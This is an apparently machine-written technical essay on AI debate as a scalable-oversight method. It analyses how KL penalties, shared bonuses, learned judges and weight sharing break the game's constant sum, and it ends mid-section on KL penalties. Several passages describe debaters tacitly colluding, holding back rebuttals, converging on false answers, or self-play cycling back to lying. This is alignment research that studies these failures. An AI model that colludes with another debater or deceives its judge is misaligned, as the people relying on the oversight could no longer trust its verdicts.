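# When AI debate stops being zero-sum: learned judges, KL penalties, shared rewards and shared weights

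## Debate as a constant-sum game and what the constant sum guarantees

AI debate is a proposed method for supervising AI systems that are more capable than their supervisors, a problem researchers call scalable oversight. Two models argue about a question in front of a judge, either a person or another model, who knows less than they do. The judge's verdict determines the reward used to train each model. A judge who could not have found the right answer alone may still recognise it after a capable opponent has attacked the wrong one.

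The theory of debate assumes that whatever reward one debater gains, the other loses. Actual training runs often depart from this assumption. Developers train the judge alongside the debaters, penalize the debaters for drifting from their starting point, give bonuses that both can earn, or use a single network for both sides. How much these departures weaken debate depends on what the assumption guaranteed.

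### The protocol and its payoffs

*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) describes a protocol in which two debaters see a question, each state an answer, possibly the same one, and then take turns making short statements. A judge reads the transcript and decides who won, and each debater tries to maximise its probability of winning. In one example, the question is where to go on vacation. Alice proposes Alaska and Bob proposes Bali. Alice objects that the traveller's passport will not arrive in time for Bali, and Bob answers that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. The judge sees only one path through the whole tree of considerations, which also includes beaches and weather, and the two opponents pick that path while looking for each other's weakest point.

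The case for debate starts from an empirical claim, that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". Where this holds, Irving and colleagues hope that honesty is the best strategy and that self-play training of the kind that mastered Go can find it. They offer a small experiment on images and an analogy from complexity theory. If both debaters play optimally, a polynomial-time judge can settle any problem in the class PSPACE, which includes perfect play in many board games.

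Let $r$ be the probability that the judge picks debater A, given how the two debaters play. A's expected payoff is $r$ and B's is $1-r$. These always add up to 1, so debate is a constant-sum game. A zero-sum game is a constant-sum game where the constant is 0. Subtracting ½ from each payoff makes debate zero-sum, with A receiving $r-\tfrac12$ and B receiving $\tfrac12-r$. This doesn't change which options a debater prefers, because it lowers the payoff of every option by the same amount. The two games therefore have the same equilibria, as MacQueen (2023) notes in a footnote to *A Proof that Coarse Correlated Equilibrium Implies Nash Equilibrium*. In a general-sum game, the total varies with the outcome, so the players can sometimes gain together.

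Irving and colleagues state that the game is zero-sum but do not analyse it as one. Kovařík and Carey (2019), in *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?*, wrote the game out in full. Chance draws a state of the world, which both debaters observe. They choose answers simultaneously, alternate arguments until the dialogue ends, and receive utilities $u$ and $-u$. The paper treats the judge's habits as parameters of the game rather than making the judge a third player, which is natural when the judge stays the same throughout training.

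### Strategies, equilibria and regret

A strategy gives a probability distribution over what to say next for every question and every partial transcript. A language model with fixed weights and sampling temperature is therefore a strategy. A best response is a strategy that earns the most against a particular opponent. If B always relies on the same quotation, A's best response is to handle that quotation in whichever way persuades the judge most often. Two strategies form a Nash equilibrium when each is a best response to the other. If two trained debaters are in equilibrium, no further training of one would raise its win rate while the other is frozen.

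Regret measures how far a learner has fallen short of the best fixed strategy in hindsight. Suppose that A has won 550 of 1,000 debates, and that the best fixed strategy, say quoting the source text at every turn, would have won 600 against the same sequence of opposing strategies. A's regret is 50 debates, or 0.05 per debate. A no-regret learner's average regret shrinks to zero as play goes on, whatever the opponent does.

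A coarse correlated equilibrium allows the players' choices to be linked. For example, suppose a training run saves A and B together every thousand steps, and one of the saved pairs is drawn at random. This joint distribution is a coarse correlated equilibrium if neither debater could do better on average by committing to one fixed strategy before the draw while its opponent still played the strategy drawn for it. Every Nash equilibrium is a coarse correlated equilibrium in which the players' choices are independent, but many other patterns of play also qualify.

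### What the constant sum provides

The classical results, which Roughgarden (2018), in *Barbados Lectures on Complexity Theory, Game Theory, and Economics*, sets out with proofs, begin with the minimax theorem. Let $x$ and $y$ stand for strategies of A and B, possibly randomised. Then

$$\max_x \min_y \, r(x,y) \;=\; \min_y \max_x \, r(x,y) \;=\; v .$$

On the left, A commits to a strategy and B replies knowing it; on the right, B commits and A replies. By the theorem, this order makes no difference. (Each debater commits to a whole strategy. The rules separately set who speaks first in the debate, which may well give one debater an advantage.) The number $v$ is the value of the game, and every equilibrium yields it. If A defends the true answer to a question and $v = 0.8$, then A has a strategy that wins at least 80 per cent of the time against any opponent, and B has a strategy that keeps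 any opponent from winning more than 80 per cent of the time. So $v$ measures how far the judge and the rules favour the truth on that question.

Equilibrium strategies are also interchangeable. Roughgarden proves that a pair of strategies is a Nash equilibrium exactly when each one is optimal in the worst case, meaning that A's secures at least $v$ and B's concedes at most $v$. The condition on A's strategy does not depend on which optimal strategy B plays. If one laboratory trains its debaters to an equilibrium $(x, y)$ and another reaches a different equilibrium $(x', y')$, then $x$ against $y'$ is also an equilibrium. Debaters therefore do not need to coordinate on an equilibrium, and neither gains from an agreement with the other. Irving and colleagues rely on the same property when they argue that, because each game is zero-sum, remembering earlier debates does not change optimal play.

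For training, what matters most is how learners get to an equilibrium when they do not start at one. Let the debaters play $T$ rounds with strategies $x_t$ and $y_t$, let $\bar r$ be A's average payoff, and let $\bar x$ and $\bar y$ be the average strategies. To play $\bar x$ is to draw one of A's past versions at random and let it conduct the whole debate; averaging the network's weights would be something else. The average regrets of the two debaters are

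$$\rho_A = \max_x r(x,\bar y) - \bar r, \qquad \rho_B = \max_y \,[1 - r(\bar x, y)] - (1-\bar r) = \bar r - \min_y r(\bar x,y).$$

Add them, and $\bar r$ cancels:

$$\rho_A + \rho_B = \max_x r(x,\bar y) - \min_y r(\bar x, y).$$

The right-hand side is the gap between A's payoff from a best response to B's average play and A's payoff when B plays a best response to A's average play. The payoff of the average pair, $r(\bar x,\bar y)$, lies between these two values, so neither debater can gain more than the gap by deviating. As both regrets go to zero, the gap closes and the average strategies approach a Nash equilibrium. MacQueen shows that a coarse correlated equilibrium of a two-player zero-sum game also yields a Nash equilibrium if each player keeps their own distribution of play but the two play independently. If the coarse correlated equilibrium holds only up to an error $\epsilon$, the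 Nash equilibrium holds up to $2\epsilon$.

The cancellation requires a constant sum. If the total payoff $u_A + u_B$ varies, the sum of the regrets contains its average over the rounds played. That average depends on which of A's strategies were played against which of B's, and the average strategies $\bar x$ and $\bar y$ don't record those pairings.

Roughgarden's example of a general-sum game has two friends choosing a restaurant. Alice gets 2 and Bob 1 if both go to the Italian one, Alice gets 1 and Bob 2 if both go to the Thai one, and each gets 0 if they eat apart. Meeting at either restaurant is an equilibrium, but the two pay each friend differently, so the game has no single value. Interchangeability fails too: combine Alice's half of the Italian equilibrium with Bob's half of the Thai one, and they eat alone. (In a third equilibrium each friend picks their own favourite with probability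 ⅔, and they eat alone five times in nine.)

If the friends alternate between Italian and Thai each week, each averages 1.5. No fixed choice would have earned either of them more than 1, so neither has any regret, and the alternation is a coarse correlated equilibrium. On average, each friend chooses each cuisine half the time, but it would not be a Nash equilibrium for both to choose independently with equal probability. If Bob chose that way, Alice would earn 1 by always choosing Italian and only 0.75 by doing the same as Bob.

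*The Hidden Game Problem* (Buzaglo, Golowich and Hazan, 2025) gives the standard result that low-regret learners in a general-sum game are guaranteed to reach only a coarse correlated equilibrium. Computing a Nash equilibrium in such games is PPAD-complete, which complexity theorists take as evidence that no efficient method exists. The weaker guarantee matters for debate because a coarse correlated equilibrium can include coordinated play that benefits both sides. If two debaters had a large enough shared interest, they might tacitly agree not to attack each other's weakest claim, and no-regret learning alone would not end that agreement.

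### Regret minimisation in a game of sentences

The standard no-regret algorithms keep a running score for every strategy, and a debater has far too many strategies for that. In his talk *AI Safety by Debate via Regret Minimization*, Hazan (2023) put the number at perhaps $2^{1000}$ and said that none of the algorithms in his own book on the subject were of use. He was presenting joint work, *Playing Large Games with Oracles and AI Debate* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2023), which applies regret minimisation directly to debate.

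The main obstacle is the computation inside each round rather than the number of rounds. With $N$ strategies and $T$ rounds, the best algorithms have an average regret of order $\sqrt{\ln N / T}$. For $N = 2^{1000}$, $\ln N$ is only about 693, so an average regret of 0.05 takes roughly 280,000 rounds, ignoring constant factors. Chen and colleagues assign the computation in each round to an oracle, an idealised stand-in for a capable AI model, which returns the best reply to everything the opponent has done so far. An exact oracle is not enough, because an earlier lower bound shows that efficient algorithms using one can still have regret of order $\sqrt{N}$. If the oracle instead adds random noise to the payoffs before picking the best reply, an existing algorithm called Follow-the-Perturbed-Leader reduces total regret to order $\sqrt{T \ln N}$ with one oracle call per round. Chen and colleagues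 treat debate as predominantly zero-sum, and in a zero-sum game the convergence argument requires only that both sides have low regret.

Their experiment tests the value of noise, not the convergence result. GPT-3.5 played both debaters and the judge on 100 reading-comprehension questions, and only the debaters could see the passage. After each of up to five rounds, the judge gave probabilities $p$ and $1-p$ to the two answers. When the experimenters added noise to the scores that the debaters saw and sampled the debaters' replies at random, the judge chose the correct answer more often than in a control with deterministic replies (p = 0.045, one-tailed). The effect is modest and the sample is small, and because the experiment did not update any weights, it does not show where training would lead. Hazan described the algorithm as "not yet practical". Chen and colleagues left experiments on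 general-sum language games to future work.

No one has shown that reinforcement learning on language models is a no-regret procedure. The theorems concern learners that can weigh every strategy or call an oracle that does it for them. Reinforcement learning makes small changes to one network's parameters after a sample of debates, with no guarantee that the network will eventually do as well as the best fixed strategy in hindsight. Pre-training alone does not give models the no-regret property either. *Do LLM Agents Have Regret?* (2024) includes cases in which pre-trained models have linear regret, meaning that their average shortfall per round does not shrink.

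Even for a true no-regret learner, the guarantee covers the average of all past versions, while developers deploy the last one. *Your Self-Play Algorithm is Secretly an Adversarial Imitator* (2026) lists this mismatch among the limitations of its own convergence result for language-model self-play. *Asymptotic Universal Alignment* (2026) notes that some algorithms have guarantees for the final version in two-player constant-sum games of this sort, but self-play in general does not. Irving and colleagues raised the concern early, saying they knew of no theory that explained why self-play should settle at optimal play. They described a cycle it might fall into, in which both debaters learn honesty and forget how to expose lies because they lack practice, and then one of them returns to lying and wins for a while. Average play over such a cycle could be close to equilibrium even while the latest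 checkpoint was in the lying phase.

### Why an equilibrium need not be honest

The guarantees so far come from the constant sum and don't require a good judge. If a judge always votes for the longer speech, the payoffs still sum to 1, the game still has a value, and no-regret learners still converge on average to an equilibrium, but one in which both debaters give long speeches. Whether truthful arguments win depends on the judge and the protocol.

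Kovařík and Carey made the distinction exact by calling a debate truth-promoting when every equilibrium leads to a correct outcome. They studied a toy version in which debaters can only reveal true facts, one at a time, to a judge who updates beliefs perfectly but will hear only a limited number of facts. The debate is truth-promoting if the answer depends on no more facts than one debater can reveal alone. If it depends on more, the debate can fail badly. For example, suppose the question is whether a hundred hidden coins show an even number of heads, and the debaters can reveal only ten. The judge's belief stays at one half whichever ten they choose, so the optimal answer for both debaters is "one half", even though the true answer is either yes or no.

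A false answer can also win outright. In *Rational Alignments of Superintelligences via Debates* (Sornwanee, 2026), a debater earns its reward when the judge adopts its answer. Suppose there are two possible answers, the evidence for the false one is slightly more persuasive, and the debate runs long enough for evidence to outweigh the judge's prior belief. If the first debater proposes the true answer, the second proposes the false one and wins. The first debater anticipates this, so both propose the false answer. They do so even though the model gives them a small positive weight on the judge being right. With two debaters, the same reasoning holds when that weight is zero, which makes the game constant-sum.

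Lechner, Pathak and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate*, object that Chen and colleagues, like Buzaglo and colleagues, fix the payoffs in advance and assume that the equilibrium answer is correct. In their own model, the debaters must learn what convinces the judge one verdict at a time, and success means few wrong answers. The constant sum is still useful there because exactly one debater loses each round, so the number of wrong answers cannot exceed the sum of the two debaters' regrets. The regret of the debater who attacks the proposed answer excludes rounds that no reply could have won. This bound assumes that the judge never errs. If the judge gives a wrong verdict in $k$ rounds, then on some problems every learner, even one that controls both debaters, makes a number of mistakes proportional to $k \cdot d$, where $d$ is the number that the best deterministic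 learner would make with an infallible judge. Opposition can also lead to more errors than cooperation. In a case that Lechner and colleagues construct, opposed debaters who each minimise their worst-case regret can answer wrongly in half of all rounds, while a cooperating pair errs at most once.

A better protocol can make up for some of a judge's weakness, but only for questions that meet certain conditions. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2025) has one debater break its case into subclaims. It proves that this debater gives the correct answer with probability at least $1-5\epsilon$ if the conclusion does not depend on a small set of evidence and the debaters make only claims whose answers they know. The proof assumes that training converges to a Stackelberg equilibrium of a zero-sum game, in which one player commits first and the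 other responds. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (2026) points out that the guarantee holds only on average and for a weaker notion of equilibrium than earlier protocols had used. Its own protocol covers the same class of problems in the worst case, with a dominant-strategy guarantee.

### Four departures

The four design choices that developers add to debate affect different parts of the game. A KL penalty lowers a debater's payoff as its outputs move further from those of a reference model, usually the checkpoint where training began. Shared rewards, such as a helpfulness score from a model trained to predict people's preferences, can raise both debaters' totals at once. Both change the payoffs, but they don't necessarily change how the debaters compete, because some games whose payoffs do not sum to a constant still behave like constant-sum games.

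Weight sharing can leave the payoffs at $r$ and $1-r$ while changing which strategies are available. A Nash equilibrium is defined by what one player could gain by changing strategy alone, but when one network plays both sides, an update that improves A will generally change B as well. With a learned judge, the payoffs may still sum to 1 at any given moment, but the function that maps transcripts to verdicts changes as the judge trains on debates. The way the debaters argue now therefore helps determine which arguments will win later.

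## Payoffs that do not sum to zero but leave the same game

Suppose a developer adds a bonus to debater A's reward whenever debater B's opening statement quotes the source text, and B writes that statement before seeing anything from A. The payoffs no longer sum to a constant, but A has no reason to argue differently, because nothing A does affects the bonus.

Game theorists call two games strategically equivalent if one can be turned into the other by multiplying all of a player's payoffs by a positive number, adding an amount that depends only on what the opponent does, or both. An example of the second change is paying a player 10 dollars whenever the opponent plays a certain strategy. Neither change affects which strategy is best against a given opponent, so the Nash equilibria stay the same. In *Game Transformations That Preserve Nash Equilibria or Best Response Sets*, Tewolde (2021)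 proves that no other rule for rewriting payoffs outcome by outcome preserves the Nash equilibria of every game.

Moulin and Vial (1978), in *Strategically zero-sum games*, introduced the class of games that are strategically equivalent to a zero-sum game. Two games are equivalent in this sense if each player ranks all of their own strategies, including randomised ones, in the same order in both games, whatever the opponent plays. Heyman and Gupta (2019), in *Rank Reduction in Bimatrix Games*, restate Moulin and Vial's theorem that two games are equivalent exactly when Tewolde's two changes turn one into the other. They also point out that two games can share all their best responses without being equivalent.

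Moulin and Vial characterise strategically zero-sum games as exactly those in which players cannot improve on an equilibrium where both use every strategy some of the time by linking their choices. The two friends choosing a restaurant can improve on such an equilibrium by alternating, which raises their average payoff from ⅔ to 1.5 each.

The strictly competitive game is an older and narrower idea. If both players change their strategies in such a game, either both payoffs stay the same or one rises and the other falls. Textbooks had long repeated that these are just zero-sum games in different units. Adler, Daskalakis and Papadimitriou (2009) could find no proof of this, so they gave two in *A Note on Strictly Competitive Games*. In every strictly competitive game, B's payoff equals a constant minus a positive multiple of A's. The forum post *zero sum is a misnomer* describes the same property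 geometrically. If each axis shows one player's payoff, all the outcomes of a zero-sum game fall on a downward-sloping line, and they still do after any rescaling.

Debate in its original form is strictly competitive, and doubling B's reward for winning does not change that. Most bonuses end strict competition because they let both debaters gain at the same time, but many of the resulting games are still strategically zero-sum.

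### Why separable terms cancel

Let $v(x,y)$ be A's payoff from the verdict when A plays $x$ and B plays $y$, so that B's is $-v(x,y)$. (The value of a game is written $v^*$ from here on.) Now add a separable term for each debater, meaning a payment that depends only on that debater's own strategy:

$$u_A = v(x,y) + s_A(x), \qquad u_B = -v(x,y) + s_B(y).$$

These payoffs sum to $s_A(x)+s_B(y)$, which varies with play. Compare them with the zero-sum game in which A receives

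$$w(x,y) = v(x,y) + s_A(x) - s_B(y)$$

and B receives $-w(x,y)$. Rearranging gives

$$u_A = w(x,y) + s_B(y), \qquad u_B = -w(x,y) + s_A(x).$$

When A looks for a best response, B's strategy $y$ is fixed, so $s_B(y)$ adds the same amount to the payoff of each of A's strategies. A's best responses are therefore the same as in $w$. The same holds for B, so the two games have the same Nash equilibria.

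Coarse correlated equilibria also match. Let $\mu$ be a joint distribution of play. If A commits to some fixed $x'$, the distribution of B's strategies stays the same, so $s_B$ cancels from A's gain:

$$\mathbb{E}_\mu[u_A(x',y) - u_A(x,y)] = \mathbb{E}_\mu[w(x',y) - w(x,y)].$$

Regret makes the same comparison over the rounds of a training run, so each debater's regret is also identical in the two games. All the convergence results for zero-sum games therefore also hold in the game with bonuses. The average strategies of no-regret debaters approach a Nash equilibrium of $w$, which is also a Nash equilibrium of the game with bonuses. *No-regret Dynamics and Fictitious Play* (Viossat and Zapechelnyuk, 2012) gives the related result that a large class of no-regret procedures converges to Nash equilibria in any game with the same best replies as a two-player zero-sum game.

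Economists have long studied games of this form. In a contest, each player spends effort to raise their chance of winning a prize and pays for their own effort whether or not they win. Hwang and Rey-Bellet (2016), in *Strategic Decompositions of Normal Form Games*, show that contests are equivalent to zero-sum games. With two players, a prize $V$, a probability $p$ that A wins, and costs $c_A$ and $c_B$, the zero-sum version pays A

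$$\left(p-\tfrac12\right)V - c_A + c_B .$$

A debate that penalizes each side for the length of its own speeches has the same structure, if neither side's speech length depends on what the other says.

That condition matters because a debater's strategy includes how it replies. Suppose A earns a bonus for a calm tone, and A's tone gets sharper when B attacks. The bonus then depends on B's strategy as well as A's, even though the developer computes it from A's words alone. A KL penalty on replies has the same problem.

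### Testing for separability

A simple check is to add up the two payoffs. If the bonuses are separable, $v$ cancels and the total is one term for A plus one term for B, with nothing that depends on the pairing. Heyman and Gupta derive the general condition, which multiplies B's payoff by some positive constant $\gamma$ in case the two players' payoffs are in different units. Write $S = u_A + \gamma u_B$. A game is strategically zero-sum if, for some $\gamma > 0$, every two strategies $x, x'$ of A and every two strategies $y, y'$ of B satisfy

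$$S(x,y) + S(x',y') = S(x,y') + S(x',y).$$

For the restaurant game, no positive $\gamma$ satisfies the equation. $S$ is $2+\gamma$ if both friends go to the Italian restaurant, $1+2\gamma$ if both go to the Thai one, and 0 if they eat apart, so the two sides are $3+3\gamma$ and 0.

A developer could run this check on real debaters by playing two checkpoints of A against two of B, using the same questions for all four pairings, and comparing the average total rewards. Here $\gamma = 1$ if a win is worth the same to both sides. A clear mismatch would show that the added payments are not separable. A match would be weaker evidence that they are, since it covers only those four pairings.

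### An example: polite or rebut

Suppose each debater can either be polite, which earns a bonus of 1, or rebut, which earns no bonus. If only one debater rebuts, the judge shifts towards it, which moves an amount $g$ from the polite debater to the rebutter. If both choose the same option, the verdict favours neither. A's payoff comes first in each pair below.

| | B is polite | B rebuts |
|---|---|---|
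| **A is polite** | $1,\; 1$ | $1-g,\; g$ |
| **A rebuts** | $g,\; 1-g$ | $0,\; 0$ |

The totals are 2 if both are polite, 1 if one is, and 0 if neither is. Since $2 + 0 = 1 + 1$, the game passes the test for any value of $g$. The separable terms are the politeness bonuses, and A's payoffs in the equivalent zero-sum game $w$ are as follows.

| A's choice, B's choice | $w$ when $g=0.6$ | $w$ when $g=1.5$ |
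|---|---|---|
| polite, polite | 0 | 0 |
| polite, rebut | 0.4 | −0.5 |
| rebut, polite | −0.4 | 0.5 |
| rebut, rebut | 0 | 0 |

Without the bonus, both debaters would rebut for any positive $g$, because rebutting wins $g$ from a polite opponent and avoids losing $g$ to one who rebuts. With the bonus and $g = 0.6$, a debater who rebuts gives up 1 to gain 0.6. Politeness is better by 0.4 whatever the opponent does, so in the only equilibrium both are polite.

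With $g = 1.5$, rebutting is better by 0.5 whatever the opponent does, so both debaters rebut and earn 0, though each would earn 1 if both were polite. This is a prisoner's dilemma, a standard example of a game that is not zero-sum, but it is strategically zero-sum. Hwang and Rey-Bellet list it among games that are equivalent both to a zero-sum game and to one in which the players' interests coincide. In two-player games with both equivalences, the opponent's choice does not affect how a player's options compare, so one option nearly always dominates. Real debates are rarely this simple, because the value of a rebuttal depends on what it answers. Even then, $s_A$ and $s_B$ cancel, as they do for any $v$, but the equilibrium may require the debaters to randomise.

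A bonus can therefore preserve the structure of the game while moving the equilibrium somewhere the developer did not want. When $g = 0.6$, no-regret learning will lead the debaters to an equilibrium where neither attacks the other's weak claims, and the convergence guarantee makes this outcome more dependable. Whether they rebut depends on the size of the bonus relative to the verdict. If the developer cuts the bonus to 40 per cent of its original size, $g$, which is measured in units of the bonus, rises from 0.6 to 1.5, and both debaters start rebutting.

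### What equivalence leaves out

Equivalent games can give the players very different payoffs. In a strategically zero-sum game, an equilibrium strategy secures only the value of $w$, but A's payoff also includes B's bonus term $s_B(y)$. When $g = 0.6$, a polite A gets 1 against a polite B. If B switches to rebuttal, A's payoff drops to 0.4, although the switch lowers B's own payoff by 0.4.

MacQueen and Wright (2023), in *Guarantees for Self-Play in Multiplayer Games via Polymatrix Decomposability*, call this kind of loss "vulnerability". They define it as a strategy's payoff with its training partners minus its worst payoff against the new opponents it might meet. The polite debater's vulnerability is 0.6. A developer who uses average reward to predict how a debater will do against an unfamiliar opponent could be badly wrong, even if the debater has reached an exact equilibrium.

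The same term gives A an interest in how B behaves. *Flows and Decompositions of Games* (2010) treats payoff terms that a player's own choice cannot affect as a "nonstrategic" component of a game. They do not change the equilibria but can change which outcomes are Pareto efficient, meaning that no other outcome would make one player better off without making another worse off. Mutual politeness and mutual rebuttal both pay 0 in $w$, but in the game the debaters actually play, mutual politeness pays each of them 1 more.

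Whether the debaters can get that extra 1 depends on how their choices are connected. When $g = 1.5$, mutual rebuttal is the only Nash equilibrium of $w$, and because $w$ is zero-sum, it is the only coarse correlated equilibrium too. Two debaters who each minimise their own regret will therefore end up rebutting. Their shared interest gives them a reason to collude, which is a common objection to non-zero-sum debate, but a debater acting alone always gains by abandoning that interest.

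The objection is stronger when one debater's choice is tied to the other's. If both debaters are copies of the same network and always choose the same option, either both are polite or both rebut, and both prefer the polite outcome. Debaters who remember one another across many debates might also sustain politeness by punishing whoever rebuts first. Strategic equivalence does not prevent mutual politeness in either case, because it concerns only what a player can gain by changing strategy alone.

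### Small payments that depend on both debaters

Many added payments will not be separable. If they are small, the debaters' average strategies still come close to equilibrium in the original zero-sum game. Let

$$u_A = v(x,y) + e_A(x,y), \qquad u_B = -v(x,y) + e_B(x,y),$$

where $e_A$ and $e_B$ can depend on both strategies but always lie between $-\varepsilon$ and $\varepsilon$. Let $\mu$ be any coarse correlated equilibrium of this game, and let $\bar x$ and $\bar y$ be each debater's own distribution of play under $\mu$. These are known as the marginals of $\mu$.

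If A commits to a fixed strategy before the draw, it faces B's marginal $\bar y$, as MacQueen shows in the first step of his proof for the zero-sum case. Since $\mu$ is a coarse correlated equilibrium, A cannot gain this way. This gives

$$\max_x v(x,\bar y) - \varepsilon \;\le\; \max_x u_A(x,\bar y) \;\le\; \mathbb{E}_\mu[u_A] \;\le\; \mathbb{E}_\mu[v] + \varepsilon .$$

A's best response in $v$ therefore earns at most $\mathbb{E}_\mu[v] + 2\varepsilon$. The same argument for B shows that B cannot push $v$ below $\mathbb{E}_\mu[v] - 2\varepsilon$ by responding to $\bar x$. Subtracting one from the other gives

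$$\max_x v(x,\bar y) - \min_y v(\bar x,y) \;\le\; 4\varepsilon .$$

The left-hand side is the gap that measures how far a pair of strategies is from equilibrium. If the debaters are still learning, their average regrets add to the right-hand side.

If verdicts lie between 0 and 1 and $\varepsilon = 0.05$, the gap is at most 0.2, or 20 percentage points of win probability, counting both debaters' possible gains together. The polite-or-rebut game shows that this bound cannot be improved. Suppose politeness adds 0.05 to a debater's payoff, rebuttal subtracts 0.05, and rebutting a polite opponent raises the rebutter's chance of winning from 0.5 to 0.6. A debater who rebuts a polite opponent then loses 0.1 in side payments and gains 0.1 from the judge, so mutual politeness is an equilibrium. On verdicts alone, each debater could gain 10 points of win probability by rebutting, and the total of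 20 equals the bound.

The win rate is more tightly constrained. No strategy of B can hold A's best response below $v^*$, so the inequality for A implies that $\mathbb{E}_\mu[v]$ is at least $v^* - 2\varepsilon$. Similarly, the inequality for B implies that it is at most $v^* + 2\varepsilon$. If the debater defending the true answer would win 80 per cent of the time in the original game, it will win between 70 and 90 per cent of debates with these side payments. But a normal win rate doesn't show that the debaters are trying. In the polite-or-rebut game, each side wins half the time whether both rebut or neither does.

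Gibson (2013) proved a closely related bound in *Regret Minimization in Non-Zero-Sum Games* to explain a success in computer poker. Developers had trained poker programs on versions of two-player Texas Hold'em with non-zero-sum payoffs to make the programs more aggressive, and the resulting strategies could beat top professionals at the real game. Gibson showed that if the two payoffs always sum to within $\delta$ of zero, no-regret learners approach average strategies from which neither player can gain more than $2\delta$ by deviating. Side payments of up to $\varepsilon$ each make $\delta = 2\varepsilon$, which gives the same $4\varepsilon$ bound, although Gibson measures the gain in the altered game instead of in $v$. MacQueen and Wright extend the argument to $n$ players, for whom the bound is $2n\varepsilon$.

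The bound is useless once $\varepsilon$ reaches 0.25, because a gap between two win probabilities can never exceed 1. It can also fail to help at much smaller values. If a good rebuttal moves the judge by only 5 points, both debaters could stop rebutting and stay within a permitted gap of 20 points. The bound also requires a limit on payoffs, and a preference-model score may have no fixed limit. Because the bound concerns payoffs, strategies that satisfy it may look nothing like those of an exact equilibrium.

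Removing the separable part of a payment first often gives a tighter bound. The derivation also works with $w$ in place of $v$, and $\varepsilon$ then needs to cover only the remainder. Hwang and Rey-Bellet prove that every game splits in exactly one way into a part equivalent to a zero-sum game and a part in which all players receive the same payoff, scaled so that each player's payoffs average zero over their own options. For a politeness bonus of 1, the shared-payoff part is zero and the debaters reach an exact equilibrium of $w$. Treating the same bonus as an arbitrary side payment would require $\varepsilon = 0.5$, which is too large for the bound to rule anything out. But debaters who are close to equilibrium in $w$ may not be close in $v$, as happens when $g = 0.6$ and they never rebut.

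*Monotone Near-Zero-Sum Games* (2025) presents an algorithm that solves nearly zero-sum games by breaking each one into a series of zero-sum problems, which takes fewer gradient computations than earlier methods. It applies to monotone games, whose payoffs satisfy a regularity condition that makes gradient methods reliable. Nobody has shown that debate between language models meets that condition.

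### When no-regret play includes dominated strategies

When a shared reward is large and not separable, debaters can have no regret while playing strategies that appear in no Nash equilibrium. Viossat and Zapechelnyuk construct a small game of this kind, which translates easily into debate. Suppose both debaters earn 1 if they discuss the same issue, either cost or safety, and 0 if they discuss different ones. Each can also hold back its best rebuttal, which lowers its own payoff by 0.2 whatever the other debater does. Giving the rebuttal always earns more, so holding back is strictly dominated and never occurs in a Nash equilibrium.

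Now suppose the debaters always choose the same issue as each other, cost in half of their debates and safety in the other half, and always hold back. Each averages 0.8. A debater who committed to one issue and always used its best rebuttal would match its opponent only half the time and average 0.5. Neither debater has regret, so this pattern is a coarse correlated equilibrium, even though all of the play is dominated. It remains one as long as holding back lowers a debater's payoff by no more than 0.5.

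Each debater could earn more by following the pattern of issues and adding its best rebuttal. This missed gain doesn't count as regret, because regret compares actual play only with fixed strategies, and this alternative changes from debate to debate. The pattern would also survive if the 0.2 went to the opponent, as it does when a rebuttal shifts the verdict, because a payment that depends only on the opponent's choice cancels when regret is calculated. The bonus for matching therefore lets no-regret debaters go easy on each other indefinitely, whereas they could not keep up mutual politeness in the prisoner's dilemma with $g = 1.5$.

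Particular learning algorithms may still avoid this. Gibson proves that regret matching, which picks each option in proportion to how much the player regrets not having used it, eventually stops playing strictly dominated strategies, and Viossat and Zapechelnyuk prove a similar result for their class of procedures. But Gibson also gives an example in which the average of a no-regret player's past strategies is strictly dominated, although none of the individual strategies is. Neither theorem covers reinforcement learning on language models. Reinforcement learning would probably find the better rebuttals in this example, where they earn an extra 0.2 in every debate, but a less consistent reward would be harder to learn from.

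## KL penalties toward a reference model

The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far one probability distribution has moved from another. Let $x$ be the policy of a debater in training and $x_0$ the policy of its reference model. The divergence is

$$\mathrm{KL}(x\,\|\,x_0)=\mathbb{E}_{a\sim x}\!\left[\log\frac{x(a)}{x_0(a)}\right],$$

where $a$ is a statement drawn from the trained policy. With natural logarithms, the unit is the nat. The divergence is 0 if the two policies are identical and positive otherwise. If a debater always makes a statement that the reference model makes 10 per cent of the time, the divergence is $\ln 10$, or about 2.3 nats.

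A KL penalty lowers the debater's reward by $\beta$ times the debater's divergence from the reference model. If winning a debate is worth 1 and $\beta = 0.1$, the penalty for always making that statement is 0.23. Language models write one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and the log-ratios of the tokens add up, so a 200-token speech that diverges by only 0.1 nats per token is 20 nats from the reference.

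Developers use the penalty mainly because a learned reward is most reliable on text similar to its training data. Munos, Valko and colleagues (2023) give this reason in *Nash Learning from Human Feedback*, and add that a developer may want to stay near a policy already known to be safe. *Online Iterative Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with General Preference Model* (2024) notes that the penalty also keeps the policy random, whereas training without it could settle on a single answer. The first reason applies to debate because a judge trained on ordinary arguments may well misjudge strange ones.

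The penalty can also make a model's behaviour easier for people to follow. *Modeling Strong and Human-Like Gameplay with KL-Regularized Search* (Jacob, Wu and colleagues, 2021) tested this in Diplomacy, a seven-player board game, using a reference model that imitated human players. Compared with unpenalised search, a small penalty raised the program's score by about 5 per cent and its accuracy at predicting human moves by about 6 per cent. Diplomacy rewards cooperation, so the gain in score may not carry over to debate.

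### The penalised payoffs

Let $D_A$ and $D_B$ be the two debaters' expected divergences from their references over a whole debate. With $v(x,y)$ as A's payoff from the verdict, the penalised payoffs are

$$u_A = v(x,y)-\beta D_A,\qquad u_B=-v(x,y)-\beta D_B,$$

and their sum is

$$u_A+u_B=-\beta\,(D_A+D_B).$$

The debaters' total payoff is 0 when both match their reference models exactly, and negative otherwise. The game is therefore general-sum as written, and the debaters share an interest in staying close to their references. If both adopt a more forceful style and the effects on the judge cancel out, the verdict stays the same and both incur the penalty. Whether this shared interest changes how they compete depends on whether each penalty is separable, which depends on the number of turns.

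### One statement each

Suppose each debater makes a single statement without seeing the other's. A's policy is then one distribution over statements, and its penalty $\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(x\,\|\,x_0)$ does not involve B at all. The same holds for B, so both penalties are separable and the game has the same best responses as the zero-sum game

$$w(x,y)=v(x,y)-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(x\,\|\,x_0)+\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(y\,\|\,y_0).$$

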